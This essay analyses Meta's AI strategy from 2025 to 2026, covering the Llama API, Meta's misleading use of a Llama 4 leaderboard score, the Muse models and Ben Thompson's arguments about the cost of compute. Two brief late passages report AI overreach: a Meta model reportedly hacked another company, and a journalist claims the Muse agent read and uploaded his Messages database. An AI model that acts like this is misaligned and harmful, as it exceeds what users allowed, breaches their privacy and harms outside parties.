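Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI* (2025) began with the Llama API, which lets a developer's program send requests to a model on someone else's machines. Meta's *Everything we announced at our first-ever LlamaCon* (2025) described the service as a limited preview, and the South China Morning Post (2025) noted that Meta gave no prices. Zuckerberg told Thompson that Meta would offer it without a large markup, at "basically our cost of capital".

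Zuckerberg wanted developers to have one version of Llama they could trust. Some cloud companies had introduced bugs when they set up Llama 4, which spoiled many people's first tests. Others ran compressed versions of Llama, which are cheaper but can give worse answers, and developers could not easily tell which version they were getting. Thompson asked why anyone would go elsewhere if Meta charged so little, and whether Meta would turn away a customer that grew too big. Zuckerberg said Meta hadn't thought that through much.

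Zuckerberg did not want a large API business because Meta earned more by using its chips to improve ads and recommendations. Thompson had defended Meta's lack of an API for the same reason. But he pointed out that Meta pays to train a model only once, however many people use it, whereas each new API customer requires more chips. So he asked whether other companies that benefited from Llama should contribute to its training.

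Zuckerberg had discussed sharing the cost of Llama with some other companies, but "so far it hasn't come together". Companies he had expected to save money by adopting Llama had started building their own models instead. He thought some would give up as training grew more expensive, but his financial plans assumed that Meta would pay for everything. Six months after Thompson's forecast, other companies were still not subsidising Llama. The licence may help explain why, since most companies could already use Llama for free, and the few very large ones that had to negotiate were the most able to afford their own models.

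### What openness earns

Thompson then asked what Meta gained financially from openness. He accepted that publishing its data-centre designs had saved Meta money, but wondered whether Llama brought more than a good reputation with researchers. Zuckerberg answered that Meta built models because its own products needed them, and that the decision to open-source Llama was "downstream from the decision to build it".

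This explains why Meta trains models, but not why it gives them away. Zuckerberg came closer to explaining that later in the interview, when he said that the more developers used Llama, the more Nvidia would adapt its chips and software to it, and the cheaper Llama would be for Meta to run. He didn't estimate the saving.

He was more forthcoming with Patel, who interviewed him the same week. Patel asked whether Meta could use other companies' open models now that there were several good ones. Zuckerberg replied that none was exactly what Meta wanted. Meta had sized each of its new models to fit on a single server and answer quickly enough for voice conversations. He also suspected that other companies released open models mainly to compete with Meta and might stop if Meta did, citing Android, which Google had gradually made less open. If he was right, Meta was paying partly to keep other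 companies' models open, though nobody could know what those companies would do if Meta stopped.

### Four ways to earn the money back

Zuckerberg described four opportunities, starting with the easiest. In advertising, a business would state its goal, connect its bank account and let Meta do the rest, including making the ads. In the feeds, AI would recommend better posts and increasingly create them. Businesses would use AI agents for sales and support in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and would pay only when the agents brought extra sales. The fourth opportunity was products built around AI, chiefly Meta AI, which had about a billion monthly users and might later earn money from product recommendations and subscriptions.

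He had some evidence for business messaging. He recalled that Thailand and Vietnam were about sixth and seventh among Meta's countries by revenue, although their economies ranked in the thirties. But these figures show demand for conversations with human staff, and customers may respond differently to an AI agent.

Zuckerberg thought two or three big successes would cover even "the massive cost of training". Thompson had already written about most of these ideas in October, and suggested two more: making virtual worlds with AI and linking every item in an influencer's picture to its seller. He then asked why Meta also needed a chatbot with its own app. Zuckerberg said some people wanted one. Many Americans preferred Apple's iMessage to WhatsApp, where most people used Meta AI, so Meta needed another way to reach them.

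### Founder control and the wish for a platform

The plan also depended on Zuckerberg's control of the company. He told Thompson that he does not have to meet quarterly targets to keep his job. In past downturns, he said, advertisers had moved their money to ads with measurable results, so Meta's revenue suffered but its market share grew. He could therefore buy more chips in a bad year, even when investors complained. Meta's stock had fallen to about $90 three years earlier and then recovered.

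Founder control lets Zuckerberg stick with a good investment while others panic, but also with a bad one, and investors have little power to stop him. Thompson had acknowledged this in *Meta and Reasonable Doubt*, where he quoted his own earlier remark that founders are free to spend $10 billion on a speculative bet.

Thompson suspected that Zuckerberg was still influenced by his old wish to own a platform, a product on which other companies build. Zuckerberg recalled that games and apps on Facebook's website had made up about 20% of its business around 2012, before people moved to phones and Apple's rules ended that. Thompson thought the loss had helped Meta by forcing it to focus on its own apps. Zuckerberg believed Meta could have succeeded with its apps and done more as well.

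Near the end of the interview, Thompson asked whether it would be all right if Meta turned out to be "just an app". Zuckerberg said that he had once admired Microsoft and wanted a developer platform like Microsoft's, but that serving developers could conflict with serving consumers and he now cared less about having one. His answer makes Llama's openness harder to explain as an attempt to own a platform. It also suggests that developers should not have expected Meta to put them first, and Zuckerberg told Thompson that Meta built Llama "first and foremost for our use cases".

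### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive, while "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (Willison, 2025). Thompson had argued in 2024 that a competitive model was enough. Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April (Interconnects, *Llama 4*, 2025).

Meta's announcement advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick in second place, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released. By the time Patel interviewed Zuckerberg, the released version was in 35th place.

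Thompson raised this when Zuckerberg complained that Maverick scored lower on some benchmarks than it deserved, remarking that it might have done better with "the right model". Zuckerberg asked what he meant, then presented the episode as evidence that Llama was easy to adapt, since a team had "steered" a version to do well on LMArena. Thompson did not press him. Even if benchmarks were easy to game and focusing on them had led Meta astray, as Zuckerberg told Patel, Meta had still used one model's score to promote another.

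*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena, found that Meta had privately tested many models there, and a table in the paper lists at least 18. Scores depend partly on luck, so a company that publishes only its best result will look better than it is, even if it never tunes a model for the test. If a company tests 18 equally good models and random error typically moves each score by about 10 points, the best score will be about 18 points too high on average.

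LeCun gave a harsher account later, as he left Meta. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. The Decoder noted that LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he had less reason to protect Meta, and perhaps some interest in criticising it. His account fits what Zuckerberg did next much better than Zuckerberg's relaxed answers in April do.

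### The superintelligence lab

Zuckerberg began recruiting for a new lab that spring. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Thompson quoted, he personally contacted hundreds of people and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. He wanted a team of about 50 to reach "superintelligence", usually taken to mean AI well beyond human ability. Some candidates turned him down partly because they found the idea vague. According to MarketMinute (2025), Meta also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead the effort.

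In his interview with Thompson, Zuckerberg spoke of an "AGI future" in which people would work less and have more time for entertainment, but he never used the word "superintelligence". He did use it with Patel that week, saying that all the leading labs were trying to create "general intelligence, superintelligence, whatever you call it". He was already thinking about superintelligence, but he didn't tell either of them about a new lab.

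Zuckerberg made his plan public on 30 July. Gerut (2025), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations*, described it as "personal superintelligence". In a memo quoted by Lee (2025) in *Meta Pivots on AI Under the Cover of a Superb Quarter*, he contrasted it with rivals' wish to automate "all valuable work". In April he had told Thompson about a similar product, a personal AI that would know people well and help them be better friends.

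Investors reacted very differently than in 2024. Meta expected its capital spending to grow even faster, yet its shares rose 10%, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). Revenue for the quarter was $47.5 billion, almost $3 billion more than analysts had expected. The results supported Thompson's view that Meta's business could pay for its AI, but they were much less informative about whether the new lab would succeed.

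### Thompson's dilemma

Thompson had reconsidered Meta's position in June, before the memo, in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. He called Llama 4 disappointing and "in at least one case, deceptive". He still thought AI would improve Meta's feeds and ads, but noted that chatbots were taking up huge amounts of people's attention, and that even time spent with Meta AI was time away from formats that carried ads more easily. He admitted the risks were "probably bigger than I appreciated".

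Thompson inferred this largely from Zuckerberg's hiring, which was so fast and apparently desperate that it suggested a serious threat to Meta's main business. But Zuckerberg had also spent billions on virtual worlds without such a threat, so his spending alone is weak evidence. Thompson also thought Zuckerberg lacked direction, and left their interview feeling that he had more ideas about AI at Meta than Zuckerberg did. That seems a little harsh, since Zuckerberg's four opportunities covered most of what Thompson had written in October.

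Thompson then set out the choice Meta faced. Language models might turn out to be like microprocessors, essential but available from other companies, in which case Meta would benefit from them without building its own. People had already used ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, and posted many of them on Meta's apps. But if somebody could build superintelligence, they would not want to share it, and a company that had waited would have nothing. Thompson wrote that "if the bet is wrong Meta is MySpace", the social network that Facebook overtook.

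This makes a strong case for spending, but it leaves out the chance that Meta spends the money and fails anyway. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion might lose everything if it doesn't build its own superintelligence, and spending $100 billion would give it a 50% chance of building one. The spending is worthwhile if the risk of losing everything is above 20%, because 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 trillion is $100 billion. If the chance of success is only 10%, the company just breaks even when the loss is otherwise certain. Llama 4 had just shown that Meta could spend heavily and still fall behind, which explains why Zuckerberg was so eager to hire better researchers.

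Thompson suggested in the same article that Microsoft should consider helping to fund Llama so that Microsoft would depend less on OpenAI, though Zuckerberg had told him in April that talks about sharing the cost had led nowhere. But Thompson's dilemma also weakened the case for an open Llama. If models became ordinary components, Meta could use other people's, and if one model became decisive, Meta would have as much reason as anyone to keep it private. Paying to build a leading model and giving it away made sense only if models were valuable enough for Meta to need its own but not so valuable that it had to keep them private.

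## 2026: Muse, heavier spending and Thompson's advice to Zuckerberg

Meta's new superintelligence lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, and Meta kept the weights private. Thompson urged the company to open them. In July he wrote a speech to investors for Zuckerberg, arguing that Meta's chips would pay for themselves through advertising. Meta opened an older Muse model in October, but Zuckerberg explained the spending on chips very differently from Thompson.

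### Meta Compute and the 2026 budget

In January Zuckerberg announced an infrastructure programme called Meta Compute. In Stratechery's *Meta AI*, an index of articles, Thompson calls it a bet that "winning in AI means winning with infrastructure" and adds that Meta would have to retreat from Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets.

By autumn Meta planned up to $145 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (October 2026). That is about four times the forecast that alarmed investors in April 2024. PPC Land put Meta's quarterly advertising revenue at $59.36 billion, or about $237 billion a year at that rate, and $145 billion would be 61% of that. The Next Web's "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out" (October 2026) reported that the boom had pushed Meta's free cash flow below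 zero, meaning that Meta was spending more cash than its business produced.

Zuckerberg committed the money before he knew whether the lab would succeed. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), an October podcast conversation with John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, he recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was about to spend $100 billion or $200 billion and nobody had seen the new models yet. He asked Alexandr Wang, who runs the lab, "are you sure this is going to work?"

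### The Muse models

Meta called Muse Spark the first product of a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work, and acknowledged that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks that a model does alone. According to monkfrom.earth's *What Meta Is Actually Betting On with Muse Spark*, Muse Spark used less than half as many output tokens as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark. If each token costs the same to produce, Meta could answer twice as many questions with the same chips, a large saving for a company with about three billion daily users.

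The same blog described two popular but unconvincing explanations for the private weights. One was that Meta had closed its model because it had won the AI race, but Muse Spark was not the best model available. The other was that Meta had lost, but a company that is behind usually has more to gain from giving its model away, since it has fewer paying customers to lose.

In August Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 and a coding tool, Muse Code. In early September it launched the Muse agent, which carries out tasks for users. Wang told Collison that his agent buys obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's agent watches him practise mixed martial arts and has to give its advice during the one-minute breaks between rounds.

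Muse Wonder, a more capable model, followed on 12 October. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index in "Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36..." (November 2026). The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. The 44 does not apply to Muse Wonder Full, Meta's stronger version of the model.

Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta kept Muse Wonder proprietary, and that Wang cited security and performance as the reasons. Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta released the weights of a lesser model, Muse Spark Open. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the release came on 15 October under the Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for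 free. Others presumably have to pay or negotiate, as the largest companies did with Llama. The claim in Meta's title covers only US models, which excludes Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

Muse Spark Open is the August model with more safety training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta's PyTorch team explained that it got the extra training because people would run it without the safeguards Meta puts around its own service. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta worked with Apple so that it would run on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they need both machines. In 2023, Thompson predicted that Apple would gain from open models because people could run them on its chips, though he was thinking of phones.

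### What it costs to use a chip

The week after Muse Spark appeared, Thompson published *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* in response to the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who had argued in January 2025 that reasoning models marked the end of the age of Aggregators. Aggregators grew huge because serving an extra user cost them almost nothing, but a reasoning model gives better answers when it produces more tokens, so every use now costs something.

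Thompson thought O'Laughlin should have looked at opportunity cost instead of marginal cost, which is what a company pays to make one more unit. If a factory cost $1,000 to build and each widget takes $10 of materials, the owner will keep making widgets at any price above $10, even if the factory never pays for itself. Similarly, an AI company has already paid for its chips, and the electricity to run them is cheap by comparison, so it will keep them busy all the time. When there are too few chips, the opportunity cost of using one for a task is the next best task it could have done.

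Microsoft, for example, had recently given many of its new AI chips to its own software and researchers, because its own products earned higher margins than its Azure cloud business. Azure grew more slowly than investors expected, although customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said Azure's growth would have been above 40% if it had received all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

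Thompson applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, which had announced Mythos in the same week as Muse Spark but offered it to only a few companies. Anthropic stressed the danger of a model so good at finding software flaws. Thompson took the danger seriously, but noted that Anthropic was already short of chips for its existing customers. Restricting access also made Mythos harder for competitors to distil and helped Anthropic keep its prices high.

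Any chip OpenAI used to serve ChatGPT's free users was unavailable to businesses that would pay well for AI agents. Meta had no cloud or enterprise customers competing for its chips, and it already earned money from consumers through ads. Thompson wrote that for Meta, "serving the consumer market comes with no opportunity costs".

Thompson concluded that Meta should open Muse as it had opened Llama. A free frontier model, he argued, would force OpenAI and Anthropic to cut their prices, and the companies that ran it would compete with them for chips. The two labs would then find it harder to devote chips to consumer products, leaving that market to Meta. He did not discuss why Meta had kept Muse private. In 2023 he had favored openness because he thought free models would supply Instagram with content, but now he wanted Meta to use one to weaken its competitors.

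Meta does have opportunity costs, however. A chip that answers questions for Meta AI cannot also improve ads and recommendations. Zuckerberg gave Thompson this trade-off in 2025 as his reason for not wanting a large API business. Meta also gives up the rent it could charge someone else for that chip, which is a cost even if it never opens a cloud business. More competition for chips would hurt Meta as well as its rivals, since Meta also buys them.

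The October release only partly followed Thompson's advice. He had wanted a frontier model to be widely available. Meta opened a version of its August model but kept the stronger Muse Wonder private, so a business that needs the strongest model still has to pay for one.

### The speech Thompson wrote

Thompson had already made many of the speech's points in January, in *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. He said that Zuckerberg had always wanted to build a platform and that this had hurt Meta. A platform has to let other companies' products stand out, while an advertising business tries to keep the user's attention for itself. Once Facebook was only an app on other companies' phones, it could fill the whole screen with an ad, so in Thompson's view "Apple saved Facebook from itself".

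He also admitted a mistake from 2015, when he correctly saw that most people's posts were too dull to hold an audience but told Facebook to pay professional publishers. TikTok found a better answer by choosing the best videos from a huge number of amateur ones. If 0.1% of a billion posts are good, that is a million good posts, whereas a publisher with 100 articles and a 10% success rate has ten.

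In July, Thompson published *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, which presents these ideas as remarks by an imaginary Zuckerberg on Meta's next earnings call. This Zuckerberg admits to being "obsessed with becoming a platform". He blames the obsession for Facebook's slow move to phone apps and for Reality Labs, on which he has spent "twelve figures", or at least $100 billion, with little to show for it. He also admits that he took little interest in the advertising business that paid for everything.

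After apologising, he gives investors three reasons to support the AI spending. First, AI threatens every digital company, and depending on somebody else's model is risky. Second, AI improves ads and recommendations, which brings in revenue directly. Third, it will create far more space for ads, because "AI makes every pixel monetizable". Thompson had made the third argument in 2024, and the same objection still applies: showing more ads raises revenue only if the extra volume outweighs the lower prices. Unlike the other two, the first reason would justify the spending even if AI never earned Meta any extra revenue.

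The real Zuckerberg had spent a year promising to help people get things done. Thompson has him drop this as "a business story" and leave work and subscriptions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta would instead give people company, entertainment and shopping in their free time. He expected people to value human contact more as they spent more time with AI.

### Renting out the chips

The script's most original proposal is for Meta to rent out some of its chips for short periods and keep the right to take them back at any time. The rent would help pay for more data centres and give Meta a hurdle rate, the minimum return a project must earn to be worth doing.

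Suppose outsiders would pay Meta $2 an hour for each of 1,000 chips, or $48,000 a day. If power and upkeep cost $10,000 a day whoever uses the chips, renting them out would leave Meta with $38,000 a day. Meta could instead use the chips for a better advertising model or a new chatbot feature.

| Use of the 1,000 chips | Daily revenue | Left after $10,000 of running costs | Compared with renting |
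|---|---|---|---|
| Renting them out | $48,000 | $38,000 | – |
| Better ad model | $60,000 | $50,000 | $12,000 more |
| Chatbot feature | $30,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 less |

The chatbot feature covers its running costs, so its managers could call it a success if there were no rental market for the chips. Because there is one, they would have to explain why Meta should give up $18,000 a day. If the chips and their building cost $50 million, renting earns about 28% of that a year before depreciation, and any other use has to beat that return. If the rent rises to $3 an hour, renting brings in $72,000 a day, and Meta should not take the chips back even for the ad model.

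The method suits ads, which earn money quickly. A training run may earn nothing for a year, so its supporters would have to guess what the finished model will be worth, and an optimistic guess can clear any hurdle. Customers would also pay less for chips they might lose without warning, which would set the hurdle too low. Thompson also expected Meta to eventually need all the chips itself, and then the rent meant to fund expansion would stop.

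Thompson has Zuckerberg promise to structure the business so that Meta has "no choice" but to follow the market. But Zuckerberg controls the company, so he could still use the chips for a chatbot even if a tenant offered more for them.

### Zuckerberg's own case

In *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August, Zuckerberg presented superintelligence as a tool that Meta would give everyone, and did not take up the script's argument. Each person would have an agent working day and night on their health, career and finances, as well as a tutor and tools for starting a business. He thought AI would matter most for invention, and that spreading it widely would keep any one group from becoming too powerful. PPC Land counted 6,542 words in the piece, with 23 uses of "balance of power" and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram".

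Zuckerberg proposed a market for computing power. Billions of people would get a free version, and those who wanted more would bid in an auction that moved capacity to whatever users valued most. In Thompson's version, Meta would use outside bids to judge whether its advertising projects deserve the chips, whereas Zuckerberg would have users pay for extra intelligence. That is close to the subscription business Thompson wanted him to leave to others.

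Thompson's and Zuckerberg's views on open models were closer. Zuckerberg opposed restrictions on foreign open models and wanted American developers to have more freedom to distil other models, as Thompson had three weeks earlier.

In October Zuckerberg told Collison that Meta was building models because superintelligence would help it run the company and because its products needed an unusual mix of skills, especially in understanding images and video. One chapter of the conversation is titled "Why the model is the product". In 2024 Zuckerberg had said that if the model became more of the product, giving it away would commoditise Meta's own business. His decision to keep Muse Wonder private is consistent with that warning.

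### Whether to trust the messenger

Mike Masnick accepted much of what Zuckerberg wrote about openness but did not trust him to deliver it. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he argued that Zuckerberg had done more than anyone to close the open web and had sued people who tried to build on Facebook. Masnick found it convenient that Zuckerberg discovered the dangers of concentrated power just as Meta was losing the AI race. The timing was also awkward because a Meta model had hacked another company only days before, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

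The best reply is that open weights require very little trust, because people who have downloaded Muse Spark Open can keep running it on their own machines even if Zuckerberg changes his mind. Fight for the Future, a campaign group that has often opposed him, agreed with him about open source and centralisation.

But this reply applies only to the models Meta releases. Meta still controls Muse Wonder and the personal agent at the centre of the essay. Zuckerberg promised that people could trust their agents with everything because nobody else would be able to see it. Pixel Envy later discussed a claim by the journalist Jason Aten that the Muse agent had read and uploaded his Messages database. His account alone does not show how the agent usually behaves, but users of a closed service have few ways to check.

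### From disappointment to support

Thompson's opinion of Meta changed considerably between August and October, though the public summaries of his subscriber updates give only the outline. In spring he had written that Wall Street "hated" Meta's results even though its core business was more impressive than Google's. But on 3 August he called Meta's latest earnings a bit disappointing and its promises about AI products "more disconcerting". The next day he praised Microsoft for a clear strategy, lower costs and AI with tangible uses.

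The Muse agent improved Thompson's opinion. In September OpenAI had solved a famous mathematical problem, which he called extremely impressive but of little importance to most people's lives. He thought Meta's agent could be "the exact opposite". On 28 September he called agents "the ultimate Aggregators" and said that providing them was the biggest prize in technology. A day later he wrote that Meta had the chance to own the consumer market for agents, but that going after enterprises was "a big mistake". His April article suggests the reason was that business customers would compete with consumers for Meta's chips, and Meta would lose the advantage he thought it had over OpenAI.

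Amazon had already blocked Muse in September. Thompson thought Meta could make a deal with Amazon, or might need Walmart's help to wait it out. Suppliers are supposed to come to an Aggregator on its terms, and Meta is far from that position if its shopping agent cannot buy from Amazon.

Agents might also damage the advertising business that Thompson wanted Zuckerberg to embrace. In January he had asked Collison what use ads would be if an agent did all the research and bought the right thing. Instagram's ads work by showing people products they had not thought of, and someone whose agent does the shopping may never see them. Meta could charge sellers for a place in the agent's recommendations, but users would then have reason to doubt that the agent was serving their interests.

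On 28 October Thompson wrote that Zuckerberg was delivering on his promise and that "if investors believe in Muse they must support Meta's spending on compute". Five days later he compared Google's disappointing earnings to Facebook's, which he meant as praise because Google was investing more aggressively than people realised. The October update was still the newest article in his Meta AI index in early December.

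His advice to investors omits a step he had included in his own script. Investors who believe in Muse must also believe that the agent needs chips, but they can still disagree about how many. An investor could expect Muse to succeed and still think that the last $20 billion of a $145 billion budget would earn less if Meta used the computing capacity itself than if it rented it to another company.
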